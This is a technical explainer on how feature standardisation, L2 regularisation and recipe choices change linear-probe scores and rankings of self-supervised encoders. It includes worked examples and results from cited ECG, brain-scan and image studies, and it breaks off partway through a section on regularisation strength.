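# How standardisation, regularisation and class weighting affect linear-probe comparisons of self-supervised representations

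## What a linear probe is and how it is trained

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train on a neural network's outputs to evaluate the network. The network is called the *encoder*. It turns an input, such as an image or a heartbeat recording, into a vector of numbers, the *embedding*, whose coordinates are the *features*. The encoder stays *frozen* during probing, meaning its weights do not change and only the probe is trained. If the probe can tell healthy hearts from diseased ones on recordings outside its training data, the embeddings must carry information about the disease in a form that a weighted sum of the features can detect.

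Probes are the usual way to test encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data and a task made from that data, such as filling in masked parts. This training produces embeddings but no diagnoses or class names, and the training losses of two methods are rarely comparable because each method minimises a different loss. A probe tests the encoders from both methods on the same labelled task.

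The resulting score depends on the encoder and on how researchers fit the probe: whether they standardise the features, how strongly they penalise large weights, how they weight the classes, how they choose these settings and whether they train the probe to convergence. When two papers disagree about which encoder is better, differences in the encoders or in probe fitting may explain the disagreement.

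### Why researchers use probes

A linear probe takes little compute to train. Most of the image encoders in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) output 2,048 features, so a yes-or-no probe on one of them has 2,049 parameters to fit, one weight per feature plus an intercept. The encoder itself has about 25 million. An analyst can also run each input through the encoder once, store the embedding and refit the probe on the stored vectors as often as needed.

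The saving adds up in a large comparison. In *Position*, a paper on how the field evaluates electrocardiogram (ECG) encoders, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained encoders and one with random weights on 131 yes-or-no labels, using sixteen probe settings for each pair of encoder and label. That required about 12,600 logistic regressions, not counting repeats on smaller training sets, and a single graphics card was enough for all their experiments.

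Labels are also scarce. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) probed encoders of brain scans on twelve tasks, with labelled datasets of 230 to 1,268 participants each. Retraining an encoder of up to 92 million parameters on 230 people risks overfitting, and a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights is less likely to overfit. Zhai and colleagues define a good representation as one that adapts to new tasks with few examples, and their main setting allows 1,000 labelled images per task.

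A linear probe leaves the encoder fixed, whereas fine-tuning, the main alternative, also uses the labelled data to change the encoder's weights. A fine-tuned score therefore reflects both what the encoder had already learned and what it learned from the labels. With a frozen encoder, every probe setting works on identical vectors, and Ye and colleagues could use the same protocol to follow one encoder through successive stages of its training. Zhai and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because it often scores higher. Researchers also disagree about whether a probe measures the right thing.

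### The procedure

The ECG study is a good running example because its appendix describes nearly every step. All five pretrained encoders learned from the same 800,035 ECGs, two from the recordings alone and three from recordings paired with text reports. The probing then went as follows.

Researchers split the labelled data into three parts. The training part is for fitting the probe, the validation part is for choosing its settings, and the test part is for the final score. Berger and colleagues mostly used 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, but kept the official split where a dataset had one. In medical data, all of a patient's recordings should go in the same part, because a probe can score higher if it was trained on other recordings from the patients it is tested on. Ye and colleagues kept all scans of a participant in one part. Berger and colleagues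 did the same for their two tasks on heart pressures, and kept only one recording per patient for validation and testing. They could not split the public CSN dataset by patient because its records lack patient identifiers, so the same patient may appear in more than one part.

The frozen encoder converts each recording into an embedding, which gives a table with one row per recording and one column per feature. The encoder is not used after this step.

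Standardisation is an optional step that subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both values are computed from the training set only and applied unchanged to the validation and test sets, so that no information about the test data leaks into the fit. Standardising can change the result because the effect of the weight penalty depends on the scale of the features.

One ECG can show several conditions, so Berger and colleagues fitted a separate yes-or-no probe for each label. A dataset with 23 labels needs 23 probes for each combination of encoder and setting.

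**Choosing the settings on the validation data.** They tried all 16 combinations of standardised or unstandardised features, four penalty strengths, and equal or balanced class weights. For each encoder and label, they kept the combination with the lowest validation loss. Many studies instead apply one fixed combination to every encoder.

The last step is to score the probe once on the test data, which must play no part in choosing the settings if the score is to be an unbiased estimate of performance. Papers differ on whether to retrain the probe first. Zhai and colleagues chose settings on 200 of their 1,000 labelled images, then retrained on all 1,000 before testing. Berger and colleagues describe testing the selected probe without retraining it.

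### What the fit minimises

Take an embedding $x$, a weight vector $w$ of the same length and an intercept $b$. The probe computes a score, which can be any real number, and squeezes it into a probability that the label is positive:

$$z = w^\top x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. For a true label $y$, equal to 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, the log loss is

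$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The cross-entropy loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct class. It is near zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct class and grows without limit as the probability of that class approaches zero.

Most of the probes in question run on scikit-learn, a free Python library, or on code that mimics its conventions. Its objective for logistic regression with an L2 penalty is

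$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \;+\; C\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\ell_i .$$

The first term, the penalty, is half the sum of the squared weights. The second adds up the losses of the $n$ training examples, each multiplied by an example weight $s_i$, which is 1 by default. The constant $C$ sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty, so a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation.

The current user guide, scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, prints the same objective in a different arrangement, as an average loss plus a penalty:

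$$\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\ell_i + \frac{1}{SC}\cdot\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2, \qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Multiplying this by the positive constant $SC$ gives the version above, and multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not move its minimum.

According to its reference page, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a penalty by default, with $C=1$, so a probe trained with the default settings is regularised even if the analyst never considered regularisation. The documentation for version 1.10 replaces $C$ with $\alpha = 1/C$ and schedules $C$ for removal in version 1.14. Papers that report "the regularisation strength" without a formula will become harder to interpret, because the value could be either $C$ or $\alpha$.

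The penalty excludes the intercept $b$ because penalising it would pull the predictions towards 50% for no gain. For example, one of the ECG labels, complete left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), applies to 2.5% of the recordings in its dataset, so a probe with all weights at zero needs an intercept of about −3.7 to reproduce that base rate. Of the solvers that scikit-learn lists, only liblinear penalises the intercept, and the guide marks this behaviour as "bad".

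With more than two mutually exclusive classes, the probe has one weight vector and one intercept per class, which it uses to compute a score for each class. Each class's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the true class.

### Five points by hand

Suppose an encoder outputs two features and a candidate probe has $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. The training set has two positive and three negative examples, each with weight 1.

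| Point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | Score $z$ | Probability $p$ | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

For point 1, the score is 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, and the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127. Point 2 is a positive example with a negative score, and its loss is well over half of the total of 2.090.

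The penalty is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. With $C=1$ the objective comes to 0.625 + 2.090 = 2.715. A probe that ignores the features altogether, with zero weights and the best possible intercept, pays no penalty but has a loss of 3.365, so the candidate is better. (At $C=0.1$ the verdict flips, 0.834 against 0.337.)

The candidate is not yet the minimum. Because the intercept is free, the predicted probabilities of an unweighted probe must add up to the number of positive examples at the minimum. Here they add up to 1.69 instead of 2, so raising $b$ a little would still lower the objective. A solver makes many such adjustments to all the weights at once. The objective is convex and, with the penalty on, has a single minimum as long as both classes occur in the training data. Each combination of dataset and settings therefore has one correct solution, which the solver finds if it converges.

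### Measuring the result

*Accuracy* is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly, normally counting a predicted probability above one half as positive. If the same five points are used as test data, the probe misclassifies only point 2, so its accuracy is 4/5. Scikit-learn's built-in scoring function also returns accuracy. Accuracy is close to useless for rare conditions, because a probe that never diagnosed the conduction fault above would be right 97.5% of the time.

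*Balanced accuracy*, or mean-per-class accuracy, is the average of the accuracies within each class. The probe classifies one of the two positives and all three negatives correctly, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The probe that always predicts negative scores 0.5.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The five points form 2 × 3 = 6 positive-negative pairs, and only the pair of points 2 and 3 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the intercept can change accuracy but not AUROC.

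*AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of all positives that it finds. One common way to compute the area is to rank the points from highest to lowest score and average the precision at each positive. Point 1 ranks first, with precision 1, and point 2 ranks third, with precision 2/3, so the average is again 0.83, by coincidence.

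The two metrics diverge when the classes become less balanced. Duplicating each negative point leaves AUROC at 0.83, because the same fraction of pairs is correctly ordered, but lowers AUPRC to 0.75, because more negatives now rank above point 2.

That difference shows up in real comparisons. On the conduction fault, Berger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.984 for CLOCS, a self-supervised encoder, and 0.973 for the encoder with random weights. The random encoder had the higher AUPRC, 0.880 to 0.676. The AUROC gap is well within its margin of error and the AUPRC gap is much better supported, so someone who looked only at AUROC would have drawn the wrong conclusion or, at best, none.

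*Macro-averaging* takes the unweighted mean of a metric over all labels or classes, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Papers on ECG encoders usually report macro-AUROC as their main metric, as did 25 of the 28 that Berger and colleagues surveyed.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. Kendall's version counts the pairs of encoders that both orderings place in the same order, subtracts the number of pairs they place in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings give −1. When Zhai and colleagues ranked 18 training methods by ordinary accuracy and again by mean-per-class accuracy, the correlation was 1.0, so the choice between these metrics did not change the ranking on their tasks.

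### Absolute scores and rankings

A change in procedure can raise or lower the scores, and it can change which encoder scores highest. People often confuse these two effects. Zhai and colleagues illustrate the difference, though with fine-tuning rather than probes. They compared four ways of preparing an image network, first with light tuning (four settings per task) and then with heavy tuning (100 random trials over a much wider range that also included longer training and higher image resolution). The scores are mean accuracies over 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each.

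| Preparation | Light tuning | Heavy tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (training from scratch) | 42.1% | 59.2% | 17.1 |
| Image labels | 65.6% | 71.2% | 5.6 |
| Labels plus a self-supervised "exemplar" task | 67.0% | 72.7% | 5.7 |
| Labels plus a self-supervised rotation task | 67.5% | 71.5% | 4.0 |

Every score rose, one of them by 17 points, but five of the six pairs of methods kept their order. Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, which overstates the change in ranking because, with only four methods, a single swap between neighbouring methods lowers it from 1 to 0.67.

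If encoder A leads encoder B by a gap $g$, and a new procedure raises A's score by $\Delta_A$ and B's by $\Delta_B$, their order flips only if $\Delta_B - \Delta_A > g$. Rotation led exemplar by 0.5 points but gained 1.7 points less, so the two changed places. Training from scratch gained 11.5 points more than training with labels but started 23.5 points behind, so it stayed last, although the gap shrank by about half.

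When two encoders have similar scores, small shifts can reverse their ranking. On one group of ECG labels, Berger and colleagues found that the encoder MERL scored 0.853 in macro-AUROC and the encoder KED scored 0.851. After they removed the rarest labels, KED led by 0.862 to 0.847. Neither score changed by much more than 0.01, and the confidence intervals overlapped before and after, so MERL's original lead was weak evidence that it was the better encoder.

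Standardisation or a different $C$ reverses the ranking of two encoders only if it raises the lower-scoring encoder's score more than the other's, by more than the gap between them. If it adds three points to every encoder's score, their ranking stays the same.

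## Standardising the features

The scale of an embedding's features affects its linear-probe score through the L2 penalty and, when researchers train the probe by gradient descent, the learning rate. Multiplying a feature by ten adds no information, and the probe can make the same predictions by dividing the matching weight by ten. But the effects of the penalty and the learning rate depend on the size of the weights. Encoders differ widely in the scale of their features, so a penalty strength or learning rate that suits one encoder can give another a poor score.

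### Scale and the penalty

If a probe has no penalty and feature $x_j$ is rescaled to $a x_j$, replacing $w_j$ by $w_j/a$ leaves every score $z = w^\top x + b$ unchanged, and therefore every probability and loss. The rescaled features allow the same predictions with the same losses, so the best probe makes the same predictions as before.

With a penalty, the smaller weight is also cheaper. Multiply all the features by $a$, and the objective becomes

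$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i\big(a\,w^\top x_i + b\big).$$

Now write $v = a w$, the weights in the original units, and multiply the whole objective by $a^2$, which does not move its minimum:

$$\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert_2^2 + a^2 C\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i\big(v^\top x_i + b\big).$$

This is the objective for the original features with $a^2C$ in place of $C$. Making the features 3.5 times as large therefore has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by about 12, and making them 11 times as large has the same effect as multiplying it by 121. An analyst who uses $C=1$ for both encoders regularises the probe on the larger features far more lightly. A later section covers a comparison of EEG features whose scales differ by 3.5 to 11 times.

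The five-point example from the previous section shows where the factor comes from. The weights 1 and −0.5 give a penalty of 0.625. If both features are 3.5 times as large, the weights 0.286 and −0.143 produce identical scores, and the penalty is only 0.051. If they are 11 times as large, the penalty is 0.005. The log loss is 2.090 in all three cases, so the penalty has less effect on the fit as the features get larger. A sweep over $C$ can undo a common factor like this if the grid covers a wide enough range.

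If the intercept is unpenalised, subtracting each feature's mean does not change the penalised minimum, because the intercept absorbs the shift. The liblinear solver penalises the intercept, so subtracting the mean does affect its result.

### Scale and the learning rate

Researchers usually train probes on large image datasets by stochastic gradient descent. The optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An example with predicted probability $p$ and label $y$ contributes $(p-y)\,a x$ to the gradient when its features carry the factor $a$. Converting the weights back to the original units, $v = aw$, multiplies the step by $a$ a second time:

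$$v \;\leftarrow\; v - a^2\eta\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

So the effective learning rate for the weights also changes by a factor of $a^2$, again about 12 for $a=3.5$ and 121 for $a=11$. If the effective rate is too high, the weights overshoot and the loss jumps around, and if it is too low, training ends before the weights have grown to a useful size. These effects occur even without a regularisation penalty, and the best-known image recipes don't use one.

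The factor is squared only under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. The Adam optimiser divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the factor enters roughly once. LARS, an optimiser for very large batches, scales each step by the ratio of the weights' size to the gradient's size, which cancels most of the factor.

Feature means affect how quickly the optimiser fits the probe, although they do not affect the penalised minimum. A feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean square of 101. The mean square limits how large a step the optimiser can take without diverging, but only the variation around the mean can help to tell the classes apart. The learning rate must therefore be about a hundred times smaller than the variation alone would allow, which slows the useful part of the fit.

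### Penalising each weight by its feature's variance

Standardisation rescales each feature by its own factor. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the training-set mean and standard deviation of feature $j$, and let the probe put weight $v_j$ on the standardised feature $(x_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$. The same probe has the weight $w_j = v_j/\sigma_j$ on the raw feature, with the means folded into the intercept. The penalty in terms of the raw weights is therefore

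$$\tfrac12\sum_j v_j^2 \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,w_j^2 .$$

The penalty on each raw weight is now proportional to its feature's variance. The absolute value of $\sigma_j w_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$'s contribution to the score.

If two features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a probe trained on the raw data needs a weight of 0.1 on the first or 10 on the second to produce a contribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under an L2 penalty of half the squared weight, these weights incur penalties of 0.005 and 50, so the second feature would have to reduce the loss 10,000 times as much to offset its penalty. After standardisation, either feature needs a weight of 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.5.

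Standardisation helps when a few large features dominate the embedding and carry little information about the label. Overall image brightness or the amplitude of a recording might be such features. A penalised probe on raw data relies on the large features because they need only small weights, which incur little penalty. It hardly uses the small features, however informative they are. Gradient descent also underuses the small features, because the large ones limit the learning rate and the weights on the small ones barely change.

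Standardisation can hurt a probe when the features with small variance contain almost no useful information. Suppose an embedding has one informative feature with a standard deviation of 1 and 500 noise features with standard deviations of 0.01. An L2-penalised probe depends on the embeddings only through the dot products between them, so each feature's share of the total variance is a fair guide to its influence. Before standardisation, the noise features have a total variance of 0.05, compared with 1 for the informative feature. Standardisation raises the noise total to 500 and leaves the informative feature at 1. With two hundred labelled examples, the probe could then fit the training labels from noise alone. A stronger penalty limits this overfitting but also shrinks the weight on the informative feature.

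The derivation does not show which of the two situations holds, because that depends on the encoder and the label. That is a reason to make the choice using validation data, as the ECG study did.

### The variants

Papers use "normalised features" to refer to several operations. The table shows how each one changes what L2 regularisation penalises, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features.

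| Preprocessing | Penalty in terms of raw weights | Depends on the axes? | Statistics from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2$ | No | None |
| Training-set z-scores | $\tfrac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2$ | Yes | Mean and standard deviation of each feature |
| Batch normalisation without learned scale and shift | Nearly the same as z-scores | Yes | The same, from batches |
| Unit-length vectors | No equivalent | No | None |
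| Full whitening | $\tfrac12 w^\top\Sigma w$ | No | Mean and full covariance matrix |

"Axes" here means the coordinates in which the encoder outputs its embedding. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves their dot products unchanged, so a probe on raw features, unlike one on z-scores, makes the same predictions before and after. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, z-scoring brings both to 1. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, each new feature is a mixture of the two with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Z-scoring then divides both by 7.1, so one direction in the data still varies ten times as much as the other. The two embeddings contain the same information, but standardisation equalises the variation across directions only in the unrotated one.

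Batch normalisation is a neural-network layer that standardises each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch, and at test time with running averages collected during training. The usual layer then applies a learned scale and shift to each feature, but probe recipes switch these off because the linear classifier that follows can scale and shift the features itself. The result differs from true z-scores in two ways. Batch statistics are noisy, so a feature's mean is typically off by 0.18 standard deviations in a batch of 32 and by less than 0.01 in a batch of 16,384. The layer also adds a small constant to the variance before dividing (0.00001 by default in the PyTorch library), which limits how much it magnifies features that are almost constant.

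Unlike standardisation, scaling each embedding to unit length divides all its features by the same number, so large features stay large relative to small ones. It also discards the embedding's length, which might be informative, and a linear probe cannot undo this because the divisor varies between examples. The scaling changes the effect of a given $C$ too. An embedding of 2,048 standardised features has an average squared length of 2,048 and a unit-length one has a squared length of 1, so $C=1$ on unit-length vectors regularises roughly as strongly as $C=1/2048$ on standardised ones.

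Full whitening removes both the correlations between features and the differences in their variance. The penalty then equals half the variance of the probe's score, regardless of the choice of axes. Z-scoring gives the same penalty when the features are uncorrelated. Whitening requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 features, and it most amplifies the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. When an embedding has at least as many features as there are training examples, whitening generally places all the training examples at equal distances from one another, leaving a penalised probe no similarities to learn from. For the smallest brain-scan dataset mentioned earlier, which has 230 labelled participants, an embedding of 230 features would be enough to cause this.

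Besides preventing leakage, taking all these statistics from the training data keeps the features on the scale for which the solver chose the weights. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people, and the training set has equal numbers of each, so the training mean is 1. A clinic then sends recordings from ill patients only. If the analyst standardises them with their own mean of 2, their values centre on zero, midway between healthy and ill, and the probe calls about half of them healthy. With the training mean, they fall on the correct side. In cross-validation, the analyst has to recompute the statistics from each fold's training portion.

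### From a learning rate of 30 to a normalisation layer

Researchers on image encoders first noticed the scale problem through an unusual learning rate. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) presented MoCo in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. MoCo trains an encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar embeddings and other images different ones. They tested it with a linear probe on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A grid search found that the probe worked best with a learning rate of 30, compared with 0.03 for training the encoder, and no weight decay (the L2 penalty as applied in gradient descent). They took this as a sign that the magnitudes of MoCo's features can differ substantially from those of features learned from labels. When they fine-tuned the encoder to detect objects, they added batch normalisation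 so that they could reuse settings other researchers had tuned for label-trained networks.

*CO2* (2020) used a probe learning rate of 15 for a related method and attributed the small features to pretraining, where the method scales its outputs to unit length before comparing them. Because the loss depends only on the outputs' direction, it does not constrain the features' size. By contrast, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, trained their probe on features from the same network architecture at a rate of 0.3, a hundredth of MoCo's. By the $a^2$ rule, a tenfold difference in feature scale would call for this hundredfold difference in learning rate, although other differences between the recipes may account for part of it.

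One remedy is to tune the learning rate separately for each encoder. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) did this on images held out from the ImageNet training set, trying rates from 0.05 to 0.4 for encoders pretrained on ImageNet and from 0.1 to 1.0 for encoders pretrained on two larger collections. These grids span a factor of eight or ten, so they can compensate for feature scales that differ by a factor of about three, but they would have been too narrow to get from 0.3 to 30.

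The other remedy is to normalise the features. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing images with most of their patches hidden. Its linear probe has a batch normalisation layer, without learned scale and shift, between the encoder and the classifier. He and colleagues included the layer because practitioners commonly normalise the inputs of classical linear classifiers such as support vector machines, and because it gives the features of different MAE variants similar magnitudes, so that all the variants can share one learning rate without a further search. They noted that the probe remains linear, because the layer can be merged into the classifier after training, and that precomputed means and standard deviations could be used instead.

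The extra layer is not redundant with the layer normalisation at the end of MAE's encoder. Layer normalisation standardises each image's embedding across its features and then applies a learned scale to each feature, so the features can still have very different variances across images.

### Seven encoders under three recipes

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, measured how much these choices matter by applying the probing settings used for one encoder to others. They used published weights for six self-supervised vision transformers (DINO, MoCo v3, Mugs, iBOT, MSN and MAE) and for DeiT, which was trained with labels. Both the encoders and the probes were trained on ImageNet. The MAE network was larger than the others because MAE was not available in their size.

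The three recipes came from DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. DINO's uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 1,024. MoCo v3's uses the same optimiser with a learning rate of 3 and batches of 4,096. MAE's uses LARS, batches of 16,384 and the normalisation layer. None uses weight decay, so an L2 penalty cannot explain the gaps below. Lee and colleagues then reran the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes with batch normalisation added. The numbers are the percentages of validation images the probe classified correctly.

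| Encoder | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe + batch norm | MoCo v3 recipe + batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 79.43 | 78.85 | 79.23 | 79.33 | 78.83 |
| Mugs | 77.94 | 72.42 | 77.67 | 77.53 | 76.03 |
| iBOT | 77.83 | 71.48 | 76.87 | 77.18 | 75.90 |
| MSN | 76.63 | 73.68 | 76.31 | 76.76 | 75.56 |
| DINO | 76.86 | 70.53 | 75.91 | 76.27 | 75.26 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.20 | 72.91 | 73.10 | 72.10 |
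| MAE | 32.30 | 59.09 | 67.27 | 67.40 | 67.35 |

MoCo v3's features score 73.20% under their own recipe and 47.84% under DINO's. If both encoders are evaluated with DINO's recipe, DINO leads by 29 points, but if both are evaluated with MoCo v3's, DINO trails by 2.7. The ranking therefore depends on the recipe, even when both encoders get the same one. With batch normalisation, DINO leads by 3.2 points under both recipes and by 3.0 under MAE's.

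The same pattern holds across the rest of the table. Without normalisation, the DINO and MoCo v3 recipes rank 6 of the 21 pairs of encoders differently, a Kendall correlation of 0.43. The three columns with normalisation rank all seven encoders in the same order, which is also the order Lee and colleagues obtained with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier has no weights to train and labels an image using the labels of the 20 training images with the most similar embeddings. For a given encoder, the two recipes differed by up to 27 points before normalisation and by at most 1.5 afterwards.

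The normalisation layer removed the penalty for using a learning rate tuned for another model, but it did not improve on careful tuning. Under their own recipes, MoCo v3 lost 1.1 points when the layer was added and DINO lost 0.6. DeiT, which is trained on labels, varied by only 0.6 points across the three original recipes even without the layer, so a badly matched recipe also exaggerates the advantage of training on labels.

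Some of the remaining gap between recipes may come from the number of layers fed to the probe rather than from feature scale. DINO's recipe for smaller networks uses the outputs of the last four layers instead of one, and it scores slightly higher than MoCo v3's recipe even with normalisation. MAE is the exception, at 67.40% against 67.35%, and DINO's published recipe for a network of MAE's size uses a single layer.

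Lee and colleagues' explanation of their result is incomplete. They plotted the feature distributions and found that those of MoCo v3 and MAE were relatively wide. By the $a^2$ rule, wide features should need a small learning rate, yet MoCo v3's did badly at 0.001 and well at 3. The distribution of all the features together may be wide because their means differ, even if each feature varies little from image to image. Batch normalisation corrects both the means and the variances, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two corrections.

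In the same study, changing the probe recipe greatly narrowed the gap between two versions of Mugs without changing which scored higher. Mugs trains on three tasks at once, and Lee and colleagues retrained it on only one, the "local group" task, to see what the others contribute. Under DINO's recipe, the full version scored 74.97% and the reduced version 31.33%, a gap of 44 points. Under MAE's recipe, which includes a normalisation layer, the gap was 8 points. Most of the 44-point gap therefore came from the probe, and the first comparison alone would make the missing tasks seem far more important than the second does.

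### Twenty-six encoders under one recipe

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, ran a broader test. They fitted linear probes to 26 encoders with and without batch normalisation, always by stochastic gradient descent for 100 epochs with a base learning rate of 0.1, and they ran a nearest-neighbour classifier with and without z-scores. Besides ImageNet they used eleven other datasets. They report that normalisation matters a great deal for encoders with unscaled features, naming SimSiam and MaskFeat, and makes no difference either way for others such as DINO. Their accuracies for identifying the family of a plant or animal on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, show the pattern:

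| Encoder | Linear probe, raw | Linear probe, batch norm | Nearest neighbours, raw | Nearest neighbours, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 9.5% | 45.9% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| MaskFeat | 8.2% | 31.4% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 50.1% | 51.3% | 40.1% | 40.5% |
| Jigsaw | 11.9% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 11.6% |

On raw features, SimSiam ranks below Jigsaw, a 2016 encoder trained to solve picture puzzles. Normalising the features more than doubles SimSiam's score.

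The nearest-neighbour columns help to separate the effect of the features' overall scale from that of their relative sizes. Shifting the features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change any example's nearest neighbours, so z-scores can only help this classifier by changing the features' relative sizes. With z-scores, SimSiam gains only 0.8 points in nearest-neighbour accuracy but 36 in the linear probe, so its features were probably well proportioned but on the wrong scale for a learning rate of 0.1. MaskFeat's nearest-neighbour accuracy nearly doubles, which suggests that large features were outweighing informative small ones.

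Normalisation did make some difference to DINO when the task was to identify the genus instead of the family, raising the same encoder's accuracy from 33.4% to 38.4%. All 26 encoders gained on the genus task, by 0.1 to 28 points. The order of 53 of the 325 pairs reversed, giving a Kendall correlation of 0.67 between the rankings with and without normalisation. One reversal was between two strong encoders. On raw features, BEiT v2 scored 44.5% and MILAN 34.7%, but with normalisation BEiT v2 scored 44.6% and MILAN 56.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain this reversal, because accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in the linear probes that Marks and colleagues repeated with three random seeds.

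This study used a single learning rate for the raw features, so its raw scores are those of an untuned probe. They don't show how well a tuned probe would do on SimSiam's raw features, but MoCo v3's results under its own recipe suggest that it could do about as well as one trained on normalised features.

Standardising can also lower accuracy. Marks and colleagues tested NPID++, an encoder trained to tell individual images apart, on a set of quick line drawings, measuring how often the right class was among the top five guesses. Z-scoring the features lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from about 48% to 38%. The features' original proportions evidently suited that task, and equalising them gave more influence to features that did not help. With the same encoder and drawings, z-scoring raised the linear probe's accuracy from about 57% to 72%, presumably because the probe can learn to give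 unhelpful features small weights and because z-scoring gave it a workable learning rate.

### Newer encoders

By 2026, papers on new training methods often standardise features by default. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), a theoretical study of masked autoencoders, puts the same kind of batch normalisation layer between its 768 features and the classifier as MAE did in 2021, and uses the same probe for every encoder it compares.

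In *IConE*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) compare a method for training on very small batches with seven others on medical images. They standardise each feature before fitting scikit-learn's logistic regression with its default penalty. They also standardise before measuring the embeddings' geometry, reasoning that different methods may encode information at different scales. Neither paper reports results without standardisation, so neither tests its effect.

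Standardising the features could matter when comparing IConE with other encoders. The IConE loss acts on embeddings scaled to unit length, with 384 features for two-dimensional images. Feeding these embeddings to the default probe without standardising them would make the penalty about 384 times as strong as on standardised features. The penalty would be weaker for a competing encoder with larger outputs. Standardising gives every encoder with 384 features the same total variance, so $C=1$ starts from the same scale for all of them, though it is not necessarily the best value for each.

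## How strongly to regularise

Standardising puts the features on a common scale, but the constant $C$, which multiplies the training losses, controls how large the probe's weights can become. Berger and colleagues call it "inverse strength" in their code, because a small $C$ keeps the weights near zero and a large one lets the probe fit the training labels closely. The best value depends on the number of labelled examples, the width of the embedding and how much of the embedding is relevant to the label. Encoders differ in the last two, so using the same $C$ for all of them can favour some.

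### From class means to borderline cases

At the minimum of the objective the gradient is zero, which for an unweighted probe gives

$$w = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i .$$

Each training embedding contributes to the weight vector in proportion to the probe's error on it.

If $C$ is tiny, the weights are close to zero and the probe predicts roughly the base rate $\pi$, the share of positives, for every example. Putting $p_i=\pi$ into the formula gives

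$$w \approx C\,n\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0),$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the mean embeddings of the positives and negatives. A heavily regularised probe therefore ranks examples by their position along the line joining the two class means. That ranking may be quite good, so AUROC can stay high at a tiny $C$. Accuracy is more fragile, because every predicted probability is near the base rate, and with fewer positives than negatives the probe calls everything negative.

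As $C$ grows, the errors on easy examples shrink and these examples drop out of the sum. The boundary then depends more and more on the borderline cases. Fitting the five points from the first section at four values of $C$ gives:

| $C$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Length of $w$ | Probability for point 2 | Points classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.023 | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 |
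| 1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 1.57 | 3.06 | 0.65 | 5 of 5 |
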